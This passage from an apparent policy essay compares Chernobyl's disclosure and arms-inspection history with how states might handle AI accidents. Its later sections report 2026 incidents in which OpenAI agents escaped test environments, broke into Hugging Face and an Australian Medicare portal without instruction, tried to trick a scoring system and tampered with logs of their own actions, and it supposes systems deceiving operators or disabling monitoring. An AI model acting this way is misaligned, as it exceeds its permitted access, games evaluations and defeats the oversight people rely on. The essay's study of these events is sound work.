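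These cases show how a limited glasnost could grow. The party had permitted some criticism for its own purposes, and people near reactors used that permission to ask about their own safety. Each success made the next demand easier. Clean-up workers, for example, went from asking the party for help to trying to supervise it. In October 1986 a group of them wrote to *Pravda* from a sanatorium about poor medical care, broken promises of housing and their lack of winter clothes. The editor passed the letter to the Politburo, and the Central Committee condemned the "unacceptably heartless" treatment they had received. By 1989 another group was trying to set up an independent organisation across the Soviet Union to monitor the clean-up and check how local officials spent the money.

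In its assessment, the CIA judged that the most significant long-term consequence of the accident might be worse tension with the non-Russian republics, and that discontented citizens could organise around it. It was too cautious about nuclear policy, which it did not expect public resentment to change, although it reported that protests had stopped several plants. ESD News' *Forty years after Chernobyl, its legacy still resonates* reports that anti-nuclear feeling later halted the whole programme of expansion. Much of the CIA's evidence came from informants whose names the censor has removed. Some of it was rumour, such as the stories of Estonian conscripts shot for refusing to work, but the general picture agrees well with what happened later.

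### Whether it ended the Soviet Union

The larger claim depends mostly on this last route. The Moscow Times' *Chernobyl* (2019), a review of Plokhy's history, reports that he treats the accident as both a pivotal cause of the Soviet collapse and a metaphor for it. Marples thinks the accident set off the movements that followed. *40 years since the Chornobyl catastrophe* (2026), a statement by Ukraine's Holodomor Museum, more cautiously calls it one of the catalysts.

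The more cautious claim, that Chernobyl helped weaken the Union, is easier to defend. In Ukraine and Belarus, where national movements were weak in 1986, the accident gave people a grievance against Moscow that did not depend on language or history and that party members could share. Ukrainians voted for independence in December 1991, after which the Union could hardly survive. In the Baltic republics, the accident strengthened independence movements that were already deeply rooted in opposition to the Soviet annexation of 1940, and these would very probably have grown without it.

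The economic argument is weaker. Zubok quotes Ryzhkov, who put the cost at about 8 billion roubles by early 1989 and called the accident a devastating blow to a convalescent economy. The CIA reckoned that 2 billion roubles was about 0.2 per cent of a year's national product, so Ryzhkov's figure comes to less than 1 per cent of one year's product, spread over nearly three years. That was a serious expense for a government already short of money, but it could not have bankrupted the Soviet Union.

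Gorbachev's "perhaps" therefore deserves more attention than it usually gets. It also suited him to attribute part of the collapse to Chernobyl. The contested elections, the loosening of party control and the refusal to hold the Union together by mass force were political decisions, many of them his own. ESD News reports that by 1991 he was limiting glasnost and offering the republics a looser union to try to contain the results.

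## Whether Chernobyl made Moscow readier to accept arms inspections

Within days of the accident, Western politicians were connecting the Soviet silence with arms control. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, said the attempted cover-up showed why treaties with Moscow needed strict verification. In an editorial of 5 May 1986, *A Valuable Lesson in Soviet Secrecy*, the Los Angeles Times argued that nobody could expect a government that kept quiet about a civilian reactor to let foreigners freely investigate a suspected breach of an arms treaty, so its promises on weapons were worth little without a firm right to check them. The editorial also recalled Sakharov's argument that when other countries cannot see what Moscow is building, they assume the worst and arm accordingly.

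The accident was less clear evidence of Soviet intentions than it seemed in May, because false reports from the plant explain much of the first 30 hours of silence. The demand for inspections was also old. According to Von Hippel and Kurokawa (2019), in *Citizen Scientist*, talks on banning underground nuclear tests failed in 1962 because President Kennedy insisted on at least five or six on-site inspections a year and Nikita Khrushchev would accept no more than two or three. Chernobyl gave the demand new force and made it more embarrassing for Moscow to refuse. It is harder to show that the accident led Moscow to accept any inspection it would otherwise have refused.

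### What Moscow accepted, and when

| Date | Step | Access for foreigners | Origin before the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 January 1986 | Gorbachev's public plan to abolish nuclear weapons | On-site inspection accepted in principle | The General Staff began drafting it in spring 1985 |
| 14 May 1986 | Halt to Soviet nuclear tests extended | None | The halt began on 6 August 1985 |
| 9 July 1986 | First American seismic station in Kazakhstan | Scientists about 200 km from the test site, by invitation | A Soviet adviser raised the idea in October 1985 |
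| September 1986 | Stockholm agreement on military activities in Europe | Each state may inspect on another's territory | NATO had proposed inspections in 1984 |
| December 1987 | Treaty eliminating intermediate-range missiles | Strict verification, including inspections | The January plan covered these missiles in Europe |

Gorbachev set out the January plan in a letter to President Reagan dated the day before the announcement (National Security Archive, 1986). The two countries would halve the nuclear weapons that could reach each other's territory, to no more than 6,000 warheads each, over five to eight years. The other nuclear powers would join from 1990, and the last weapons would go by the end of 1999. All this depended on both sides giving up space weapons, so Reagan would have to abandon his Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a planned defence against missiles. Gorbachev accepted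 verification by "national technical means", such as satellites, and by on-site inspection, and offered to discuss any additional measures. He also told Reagan that the Soviet delegation in Stockholm had clear instructions to work for success.

These offers had conditions. Gorbachev would allow inspectors to check a halt to testing only "if necessary", and the Los Angeles Times noted in its editorial that he used the same phrase in his offer on troop withdrawals from Central Europe. In April 1986 Soviet negotiators said foreigners could watch chemical weapons plants being destroyed, but only plants that Moscow chose to declare. Before the accident, the Soviet government had accepted inspection in principle but kept control over how it would apply.

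The test moratorium gave Moscow a reason to invite inspectors, although it did not itself provide for any. The United States refused to join, and its officials suggested that the Soviet side might be cheating with small explosions. Gorbachev extended the halt four times before it expired on 1 January 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Apparently Ready to Resume Nuclear Tests*. He announced one extension in his television address on Chernobyl, so in this case at least he publicly linked the accident to arms control, but the policy was already nine months old.

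### The seismologists in Kazakhstan

Yevgeny Velikhov, vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences and an adviser to Gorbachev, met the American physicist Frank von Hippel in Copenhagen in October 1985. Velikhov suggested that a credible third party could visit the Soviet Union to verify that it was not testing nuclear weapons. Von Hippel looked for volunteers, and when he reported back in Moscow in April 1986, Velikhov replied, "Let's invite them to Moscow!" Von Hippel does not give the day, so the invitation may have come before or after the Chernobyl explosion, but he describes it as the next step in a six-month-old plan.

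The volunteers who could go to the Soviet Union came from the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group. Thomas Cochran, who led the project, describes it in *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). He proposed it at a workshop in Moscow on 22 May 1986. Six days later Velikhov had the Soviet government's approval for the basic idea and signed an agreement. The American team arrived on 4 July and set up the first station, at Karkaralinsk, on 9 July. By the end of August, Soviet and American scientists were jointly staffing three stations around the Semipalatinsk test site.

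Seismometers so close to a test site can pick up weak, high-frequency signals that fade over longer distances. These signals could reveal a test that a state tried to hide behind an earthquake. Von Hippel showed Gorbachev a recording in which a large earthquake had buried the signal of a small Soviet test. The earthquake's energy was mostly at low frequencies, and filtering these out made the test visible. Cochran cites a study which estimated that 40 stations, 25 of them inside the Soviet Union, could verify a ban on all but the smallest tests. The three stations were a demonstration and were far too few to police a treaty.

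The Americans were guests with no right to be there, and the Soviet side also kept control of the equipment. When it resumed testing on 26 February 1987, it required the Americans to switch off their instruments around each explosion. One military official flew in to seal them and another to release them, and because transport was poor, the stations were down about half the time in the first weeks. Cochran did not think this defeated the purpose, which was to show that seismologists could detect unannounced tests. He also pointed out that the NRDC was now getting advance notice of Soviet tests, which Moscow had never given before.

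Velikhov later told von Hippel that Gorbachev had taken the project to the Politburo, where hardliners strongly opposed letting foreigners monitor Soviet nuclear activities. Afterwards Gorbachev suggested dropping it, and Velikhov answered, "Sorry, boss, they're already there." The story is second-hand and makes Velikhov look good. It is also in slight tension with Cochran's account of official approval in May, though approval of the basic idea may not have involved the whole Politburo. If the story is roughly true, it is evidence against the view that Chernobyl had won the leadership over to inspections, because more than two months after the explosion much of the Politburo still opposed even this limited access and Gorbachev was willing to give way.

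### The Stockholm inspections

The Stockholm conference opened in January 1984 with 35 states, including the United States, Canada and almost every country in Europe. Its task was to reduce the risk of a surprise attack or accidental war. According to Kosaka's *Overcoming the Second Cold War*, the two sides were far apart. NATO wanted countries to exchange military information, announce manoeuvres in advance, admit observers and accept inspections from the Atlantic to the Urals. The Soviet Union and its allies preferred declarations, such as a pledge not to use nuclear weapons first, and had tried to avoid strict verification in the earlier talks on the conference's terms.

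On 19 August 1986 the Soviet ambassador, Oleg Grinevsky, told the Stockholm conference that Moscow could agree to on-site inspections. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets OK Limited On-Site Inspections* described these as limited but mandatory, so the offer differed from the invitation to the seismologists. The details were still unsettled in September, when Grinevsky and his military adviser flew home for consultations 11 days before the end of the talks, as the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Recalls Top Negotiators From Stockholm Security Talks* reported. Lundin quotes the final document as giving every participating state "the right to conduct inspections on the territory of any other participating State" within the agreed zone. He adds that military establishments in several countries, not only the Soviet Union, had resisted this.

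The Stockholm agreement covered only conventional forces and gave nobody access to nuclear weapons, but it established a principle of on-site inspection that later treaties could use. Zubok, in *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, considers the Stockholm inspections essential to carrying out the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Gorbachev and Reagan signed in Washington in December 1987. If Chernobyl changed any Soviet decision about inspections, it was most likely the decision to accept the Stockholm agreement, because that was the first time Gorbachev's government took on a binding duty to admit inspectors, and it did so within five months of the accident.

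### The case for an effect

Zubok thinks the accident changed policy. In his account, Gorbachev wavered in early 1986 between abolishing nuclear weapons and the orthodox view that the Soviet Union must match the United States, and Chernobyl "forced his hand". The evacuation and the mobilisation of troops reminded officials of the Second World War, from which they had learned to arm and keep secrets, but the accident suggested that secrecy was dangerous. Gorbachev also used the disaster to attack the heroic image of the Soviet nuclear programme. According to Zubok, Gorbachev then resolved to achieve a breakthrough in arms control, and the Stockholm agreement was the first result.

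The participants' recollections support part of this. Shevardnadze later wrote that the tragedy "tore the blindfold from our eyes". The Cipher Brief quotes Gorbachev as saying in 2006 that Chernobyl had opened his eyes "like nothing else", and also quotes his comparison of a single SS-18 missile to a hundred Chernobyls. A conference guest told Peace Magazine that Velikhov, who had worked on the clean-up, said in 1986 that it had deepened his commitment to disarmament. Velikhov was probably sincere, but he had proposed foreign monitoring of the test site half a year before the accident.

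Chernyaev writes in his memoirs that Gorbachev tried a new argument on former American president Richard Nixon, who was visiting Moscow. Gorbachev said that an arms race was pointless because the weaker country could set off all its warheads on its own soil, killing itself at once and its enemy slowly. Chernobyl very likely contributed to this image of fallout drifting across borders. But Gorbachev's argument was against seeking nuclear superiority and has no bearing on whether to admit inspectors.

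The same problem affects the best-known contemporary quotation. On 5 June 1986 Gorbachev told the Politburo that after one or two more accidents like this "we would get it worse than from a total nuclear war". The National Security Archive reads this as a sign that he was thinking about the threat from nuclear weapons. In Chernyaev's notes, however, Gorbachev is demanding discipline from the ministries and complaining about the expense. Lost production had already reached 1.8 billion roubles, and spending on the site was about 2 billion. He used nuclear war as a measure of how bad another reactor accident would be, and did not mention treaties or inspectors.

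The Washington Post suggests a more promising link, that Chernobyl helped firm up Gorbachev's commitment to arms control by making him trust the military-industrial complex less. In his memoirs, Gorbachev attributed this loss of trust to the faulty reactor design. People in that complex were among the chief guardians of Soviet secrecy, so he might well have overruled them on inspections once he no longer believed them. This is plausible, but it rests on what Gorbachev wrote afterwards.

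Western governments were less sure that the accident would help their side of the argument. The State Department's strategy paper of 3 May, reprinted by The Crises Research Project, warned that public opinion might press Washington for concessions on nuclear arms even harder than it pressed Moscow. In Zubok's view, Gorbachev also saw an opportunity in this public pressure. Offering inspections would have helped him use it by answering the main Western objection to his proposals, but the offer would also have answered that objection in January, before the accident.

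### The case against

The January plan, the most obvious difficulty, came from the military, which had the most secrets to protect. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* draws on the memoir that Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, chief of the General Staff, wrote with the diplomat Georgy Kornienko. Akhromeyev's staff began work on the plan in secret in spring 1985, had a draft by midsummer, and waited until after Gorbachev's first meeting with Reagan to show it to him. On 18 January 1986 Chernyaev wrote in his diary that Gorbachev seemed to have really decided to end the arms race "at all costs".

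The plan accepted inspections on paper, but Akhromeyev resisted on-site inspections when they became a practical matter. Chernyaev later came to think the plan was mainly military propaganda. According to a separate National Security Archive page, Gorbachev's spokesman Andrei Grachev has said that Gorbachev "trapped" his own military by adopting its proposal. The generals had endorsed deep cuts with verification, so they could hardly object in principle when he pursued them.

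Hotta (2021), who studied the Soviet side of these talks, concludes in *Resurgence of the Stockholm Conference* that the accident was "not the decisive impetus". Hotta agrees that Soviet diplomacy changed little in the months after the January announcement, which leaves open the possibility that Chernobyl prompted Moscow to act on it. But Hotta credits Gorbachev, Shevardnadze and the negotiator on the spot, who together overcame opposition from the KGB and the military. Shevardnadze had taken over the foreign ministry in 1985 and gave his negotiators more freedom than Gromyko had. The conference was also due to close on 19 September, so August was about the last chance for a concession, regardless of the accident in April.

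Economic pressure and bargaining with Washington also pushed Moscow towards accepting inspections. Before meeting Reagan at Reykjavik in October 1986, Gorbachev told his colleagues that they would lose another round of the arms race because "we are at the limit of our capabilities". He also badly wanted the American Pershing II missiles, which he called "a gun pressed to our temple", out of West Germany. Both aims required treaties, and the Americans would not sign treaties without inspections. At Reykjavik he promised Reagan that he would go as far on verification as necessary. Chernobyl added to the economic pressure, so the two causes cannot be fully separated. Zubok writes elsewhere that the disaster wrecked whatever long-term calculations the leadership had made.

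On 28 May 1987, before the INF Treaty was signed, a young West German named Mathias Rust flew a light aircraft from Finland to Moscow and landed on Red Square. Gorbachev used the embarrassment to replace the defence minister and begin a purge of the high command, much as he had used Chernobyl against the heads of the nuclear industry. The generals who might have obstructed the treaty lost their influence because of this air defence failure, which makes it harder to attribute the treaty's inspections to Chernobyl.

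Post Alley's *Forty Years Ago this week* (2026) argues, on the contrary, that Moscow's handling of Chernobyl ruined the chance of abolishing nuclear weapons. But it also reports that Reagan's attachment to SDI prevented an agreement at Reykjavik, an explanation that does not depend on Chernobyl.

### What would settle it

To show that Chernobyl changed a decision, a historian would need something like the following:

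- negotiating instructions from before 26 April that rejected compulsory inspections, and new ones that accepted them and gave the accident as a reason;
- a record of a general or KGB officer dropping his opposition because of Chernobyl;
- a Politburo discussion in which somebody used the accident to argue for admitting inspectors, and won.

No document discussed here shows that Chernobyl made Moscow readier to accept arms inspections. The memoirs show that the accident made nuclear war easier to imagine, and Gorbachev's speeches that summer were more emphatic about it, which is evidence of a change in tone. In late May he told Soviet diplomats that peace was "the value above anything", but he had already set out the central idea, that countries depend on each other in the nuclear age, at the party congress in February, before the accident.

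Soviet handling of the accident also suggests that openness about reactors and openness about weapons developed separately. The openness Gorbachev called for on 3 July exempted military matters, which are what arms inspectors examine. The Crises Research Project also reprints a list dated 8 July that classified any information "revealing the true causes of the accident". The Americans opened their seismic station in Kazakhstan the next day.

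The missing evidence may still exist in closed archives. Almost all the working records of Politburo sessions remain secret, according to the National Security Archive, and Savranskaya and Blanton note that historians have no access to the General Staff's archives, which would cover officers' arguments about Stockholm. The available evidence supports Hotta's judgement better than Zubok's. Chernobyl probably weakened the defenders of secrecy and may have brought the Stockholm concession forward by some weeks or made it a little more generous, but Moscow was already moving towards inspections and had strong reasons to continue.

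## Whether an AI accident could force a secretive state to open up

People who expect a serious accident with artificial intelligence (AI) to push governments into cooperating often cite Chernobyl, although the openness that followed it was selective. In AI policy, a "warning shot" is a harmful event that falls short of the worst case but makes the danger plain to governments and the public.

### The argument that crises produce rules

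In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, written for the London research institute Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that binding international rules on the most advanced AI are close to impossible at present. The United States can regulate its own companies if it chooses, so it has little reason to accept limits by treaty. China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its models' weights, the numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. A crisis could change this for a short time, because it would make doing nothing a worse option and weaken whoever normally blocks action. They do not wish for a crisis, and they warn that unprepared governments may get bad rules out of it.

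Wilkinson and colleagues mention Chernobyl several times, but their case studies are the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry attack of 2017 and Covid-19. The financial crisis led to lasting reforms because banks failed in all the major economies at once, experts understood how the crisis spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the powers to respond. WannaCry, a program that locked computer files and demanded a ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It led Britain to reorganise its cyber defences but produced few international rules, because no international body was responsible for such attacks.

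They write that Chernobyl brought about conventions which "Cold War tensions had previously blocked". This overstates the earlier obstacle. The IAEA's Board put off a treaty in 1982 mainly because its members expected a long negotiation. The difference matters for AI because a shock can easily overcome reluctance to start a tedious negotiation, but it has much more to overcome when two rivals each think they can win.

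Other disasters have had mixed results. Three Mile Island led to guidelines, and Fukushima to a non-binding action plan. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in 1987 states agreed to limit the chemicals responsible. But states had adopted a framework treaty two months before the report, and manufacturers were already working on substitutes. A shock seems to work best when it pushes people to finish something they have mostly prepared.

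Chesterman and Hall (2026), who both served on the UN's advisory body on AI, argue in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* that if governments wait for a crisis before building serious institutions, "we will already have failed". They propose an international AI agency that willing states could start without waiting for the United States and China. They also think the main difficulty is between governments and private companies, more than between East and West.

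Both sides, including Wilkinson and colleagues, want governments to draft agreements now, but they disagree about how much governments will do before an accident. The nuclear record gives some support to each side. Experts wrote useful guidelines in 1984 and 1985, but states made them binding only after the Chernobyl explosion.

A secretive government could sign a treaty on notification after another country's accident and still conceal its own. The 1986 conventions applied only to future accidents, so they don't explain why Moscow disclosed the Chernobyl accident.

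### What worked in 1986

Five conditions seem to have mattered:

- The harm crossed borders, which gave foreign governments a reason to demand an explanation.
- The fallout was a physical trace that outsiders could measure and follow back to its source.
- Gorbachev could gain from openness, which helped him against ministries that had escaped control.
- Moscow needed foreign trust for its arms proposals and for the future of its nuclear industry.
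- The IAEA was ready to act, and the Soviet Union already belonged to it.

The first two conditions created most of the pressure on Moscow to announce the accident on 28 April. The others help explain why it went further and sent a delegation to Vienna in August. The waste-tank explosion in the Urals, which Moscow hid for decades, met almost none of the conditions.

An AI accident could easily meet the first condition. An AI agent, a program that works through a long task by itself, can break into a computer on another continent as easily as one next door. Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how far the comparison with Chernobyl holds beyond this condition.

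### The incidents of 2026

On 16 July Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced that it had stopped an intrusion into its systems. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the entire intrusion. The company had reported it to law enforcement but did not know which AI model the system used.

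OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data were affected. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) gives the dates that followed. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert, and on 20 July staff found evidence that the company's own agents were responsible. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the event as a cyberattack that day. OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July. It had been testing how well the agents could hack, with some safeguards removed, and they had broken out of the test and attacked Hugging Face without being told to.

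The other incident took much longer to come out. Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. It reached non-public files, though OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address where the public can report security flaws, and nobody at the agency noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office learned of the breach on 19 September.

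| | Chernobyl | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sign to outsiders | Forsmark alarm, about 56 hours after the explosion | Hugging Face's own security system, within days | None before OpenAI's email |
| When those responsible understood | About 30 hours after the explosion | 20 July, about nine days after the break-in | By 12 August, 54 days after the break-in |
| When they told those affected | About two days later | Within about a day | 29 days later |
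| What outsiders worked out alone | Almost everything, including the source | That an AI agent had done it | Nothing |

Much like the Swedish engineers at Forsmark, Hugging Face found the trouble in its own systems and made it public before the source had admitted anything. But the Soviet leadership had known for a day that the accident was serious when the Forsmark alarm went off, whereas OpenAI apparently learned only on 20 July that its agents were involved. OpenAI was partly at fault for not knowing sooner. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company had missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

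No outside party detected the Medicare breach in the way that Sweden's Forsmark nuclear plant detected fallout from Chernobyl. At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. Gorbachev had given much the same reason for not speaking publicly about Chernobyl until 14 May 1986. Kwon said OpenAI had learned that it was better to tell those affected even when it had only partial information, which is also how the Notification Convention is meant to work.

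The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Kwon opened with an apology. The prime minister had already said he was deeply disappointed by the delay, but his own government had not hurried to publish either. Although it was elected and was itself the victim, it wanted some control over the timing. Ministerial staff worried that OpenAI might announce the breach first, and the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to publish nothing without mutual agreement. The prime minister told the public in late September.

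OpenAI did not disclose everything willingly. On 7 September Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had linked agents' activity on a German wiki to the company. The activity stopped abruptly after people with apparent OpenAI connections visited the site, so the researchers inferred that the company probably knew about it and shut the agents down. If they are right, OpenAI apparently chose not to disclose it. OpenAI also invited two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the Hugging Face incident, but asked them to cover only the week from 7 to 13 July.

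A state laboratory would face much weaker pressure to disclose an accident than these companies did in an open society. Hugging Face could publish its findings without asking a ministry, journalists could press OpenAI about what it had left out, and a parliamentary committee could question a senior OpenAI executive in public. OpenAI also had customers and investors to reassure. Under this pressure, it admitted one incident within about a day, took a month to report another and seems to have kept quiet about the wiki.

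### What trace a closed laboratory would leave

An AI accident that stayed inside the laboratory might leave no trace that a foreign government could detect. For example, a system might deceive its operators or switch off their monitoring without ever reaching an outside network. That could still be a very important warning. The nearest nuclear parallel is the RBMK reactor's control-rod defect, which engineers found at Ignalina in 1983 without any release of radioactive material for foreigners to detect.

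Outsiders might notice that a large data centre had suddenly stopped drawing power, but operators shut computers down for many ordinary reasons. The useful evidence would be the laboratory's own logs, which its managers could lock away or delete, whereas Soviet officials could not remove the fallout that had reached Sweden. In July even the logs were not fully reliable, because OpenAI's agents had worked hard to tamper with records of their own actions.

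That leaves disclosure by people, such as employees who may leak, emigrate or let something slip on a phone line that a foreign intelligence service is monitoring. This has worked before, but slowly. Moscow admitted the Urals explosion 13 years after Zhores Medvedev's account of it came out in the West.

An AI accident that spread onto the internet would leave more evidence. Hugging Face used AI tools to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the intruder's movements in hours, but it still could not tell whether the model behind the intrusion belonged to a company or was freely downloadable. After Chernobyl, investigators could infer the direction of the source from the wind and its nature from the mixture of isotopes. Computer traffic is much less informative because an intruder can pass through machines in several countries, and OpenAI's agents had used other companies'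 services on their way.

Governments can identify the source of an incident better than a private company can, because they can combine technical clues with information from their intelligence agencies. But the United States took seven months to publicly blame North Korea for the WannaCry cyberattack. A state can also deny responsibility after being named, as Russia did over the ruthenium-106 cloud of 2017.

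### Telling an accident from an attack

Even if the victim correctly identified whose AI agent had caused the harm, it would still have to guess whether anyone had intended it, because a runaway agent and an agent under orders can use the same stolen passwords and software flaws. This problem hardly arose with the fallout from Chernobyl, since the Swedish government did not think the Soviet Union had blown up its own reactor to hurt Sweden.

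If an AI agent breaks into a system and then searches for something that would be useless to a spy or a criminal, the break-in might well be an accident. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to learn how an automated scoring system worked, so they could trick it into passing their answers. METR and Redwood Research established this by reading the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. Hugging Face could not have done so alone, because the best evidence of the agents' purpose was on OpenAI's computers.

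Speaking to VOA after the American and Chinese leaders met in September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American research institute, distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks. Her colleague Kyle Chan, also speaking to VOA, gave the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If patients died, the victim's government would probably treat the event as an attack until somebody gave it good reason not to.

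### Why a government might hide the accident

A government that admits its agent has escaped would also reveal to other countries roughly how advanced the agent was and which defences it had beaten. Those countries would then repair the software flaws it had used, some of which an intelligence service might have wanted to keep for its own use. Wilkinson and colleagues note that developers already have commercial reasons to withhold what they know about their systems' abilities, and security reasons not to disclose vulnerabilities.

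The Soviet Union had less to lose in this respect. Chernobyl revealed that a Soviet reactor was worse than its makers had claimed, and foreign specialists already knew the design well enough to recognise a false account. A government with a secret AI system could lie with much less risk, because outsiders could not check its account against a published design.

A secretive state could also blame an enemy, claiming that foreign hackers had stolen the model or given it false instructions. Such a claim would be hard to disprove and might occasionally be true. In 1986 Moscow accused the West of exaggerating the accident, but it could not plausibly say that the fallout came from another country's reactor.

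A state would be even less likely to be open about an accident if military work were involved. Moscow could explain Chernobyl partly because it was a civilian power station. A laboratory that also builds AI for the armed forces or security services would be more like the missile range at Nyonoksa.

However, admitting an accident can also advertise what an AI system can do. In its first statement on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI (2026) described its models' hacking abilities as state of the art. A government might also want its rivals to know how capable its systems were, but it would more likely choose a demonstration it controlled.

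Whether a leader gained from openness would depend on whether he could blame others for the accident. Gorbachev had led the party for just over a year when the reactor exploded, and he could blame men who had run the nuclear industry for decades. A leader who had promoted the national AI programme himself would find this harder, though he might still make a laboratory director the scapegoat.

How much a state needs foreign trust depends on whose trust it is. Many poorer countries rely on the United States or China for AI technology, so a state that wanted to sell to them would have some reason to show that its systems were safe. OpenAI had a similar reason to apologise in Australia, where it wanted the public's confidence. The two main rivals may have less reason to seek each other's trust. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, said after the September summit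 that its limited results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow. He thinks China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up. Gorbachev wanted agreements partly because he expected to lose the next round of the arms race, whereas a government that expects to win, or at least to draw level, has less need for its rival to believe it.

No international body for AI yet has anything like the IAEA's experience and standing. The UN held the first session of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, a network of national institutes is developing shared ways to test AI systems, and the United States and China agreed in September on a channel for reporting incidents. These efforts are new, so the institutions responding to an accident in the next year or two would have much less practice than the IAEA had in 1986.

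### SARS and Covid-19

China's handling of two epidemics is a better guide than Chernobyl to the lasting effects of forced openness, because the same state faced a similar crisis twice.

The first known cases of SARS, a dangerous new lung disease, appeared in Guangdong province in southern China in November 2002. Chinese officials reported about 300 cases to the World Health Organization (WHO) on 11 February 2003, a day after the WHO had heard rumours of an epidemic from other sources. Travellers then carried the virus to Hong Kong, Vietnam, Singapore and Canada. In April Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, told journalists that the authorities were concealing cases in Beijing's military hospitals. On 20 April the government dismissed the health minister and the mayor of Beijing, and raised the city's official count from 37 to 339.

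The SARS case closely resembles Chernobyl. The virus had spread abroad, and foreign doctors could identify it in their own patients. China depended on foreign trade and investment, and the WHO was already coordinating the response. President Hu Jintao and Premier Wen Jiabao had taken office only the month before, so they could present candour as a change from how others had behaved.

States took two years after the SARS outbreak to strengthen the International Health Regulations. The old version had required them to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever, so China had broken no rule by keeping quiet about SARS. Under the version adopted in 2005, a government has 48 hours to assess a suspicious outbreak and must tell the WHO within 24 hours of concluding that it may be an international emergency. The WHO may also act on unofficial reports and ask the government to confirm them. These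 duties are considerably stricter than those in the Notification Convention, which sets no deadline in hours.

International reporting rules did not prevent concealment of the Covid-19 outbreak in Wuhan. On 31 December 2019 the city's health authority announced 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia. The WHO learned of them from the city's website and online reports, asked Beijing for details on 1 January 2020 and received them on 3 January. Meanwhile, police reprimanded doctors who had warned their colleagues. Chinese laboratories had the virus's genetic sequence within the first days of January, but it became public only on 11 January, when one team published it without official permission. Only on 20 January did officials acknowledge that the disease was clearly spreading between people.

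China still gave public notice faster than it had with SARS, within weeks of the first known cases instead of after about three months. The regulations may have helped, along with better laboratories and a public used to the internet. But for nearly three weeks officials withheld the fact that mattered most to everybody else, that the virus was spreading from person to person.

Afterwards the quarrel over the origin of the virus made the Chinese government more defensive. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry. The next month China put heavy duties on Australian barley, officially because of unfair pricing. Wilkinson and colleagues use Covid-19 as their example of failure, which they blame on the dispute over the virus's origin, the loss of trust in experts and how easily governments could accuse one another. An AI accident would probably have all three problems, and its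 origin could be harder to establish than that of a virus, which any competent laboratory can sequence.

Openness after SARS therefore depended partly on who was in power. The 2005 rules were still in place in 2020, but Xi Jinping had by then led the party for seven years and had no recent predecessor to blame, so candour no longer offered the political advantage it had given new leaders.

### Whether an accident would deepen secrecy

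Some of the same evidence supports a gloomier forecast, in which an AI accident makes governments more secretive and more competitive. A government that saw a rival's agent break through good defences might conclude that it needed such a system itself, or quickly needed a better one. It would then classify the research and tighten control over its staff, the people most likely to reveal the next accident. It might also dismiss the rival's apology as a trick. Such secrecy has a nuclear precedent in a Soviet list from July 1986, which classified the true causes of the Chernobyl accident.

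The incidents of 2026 do not clearly support this forecast. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the July events a "warning shot", and the company held back some of its training afterwards. Australia began to consider compulsory reporting of AI-related security incidents, and OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome it. Within about two months of the break-in, the United States and China agreed to talk about such incidents, though President Trump made clear that he did not want to share his country's lead. Governments can evidently exchange warnings while they compete. But these were easy cases, because the harm was slight and the source had admitted its role.

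Silence about an AI accident carries a risk that silence about fallout did not. If an agent from a state's laboratory shut down hospitals in a nuclear-armed country and that state kept quiet, it might be accused of an act of war. Its safest course could be to admit the accident at once and help stop the agent. But a government that had ordered such an attack would also call it an accident, so to be believed, the state would probably have to show some of the agent's instructions and logs. It could do this without giving away the model's weights, much as Moscow explained the reactor accident without discussing its nuclear weapons.

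This reply is persuasive only when the harm is serious and the victim already has a fair idea of its source. A government whose AI agent had read a few files on a foreign portal would gain nothing by confessing, and one whose accident had affected nothing outside the building would face no accusation. Even when the harm is serious, the responsible government might tell the other government more than it told its own citizens, as Moscow did on 29 April 1986.

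## Rules for notifying other states of an AI accident

No treaty requires a government to tell another about an AI accident. The closest thing is a communication channel that the United States and China announced on 25 September 2026, but neither government has published rules for using it. Most binding duties to report an AI accident require companies to notify their own regulators.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

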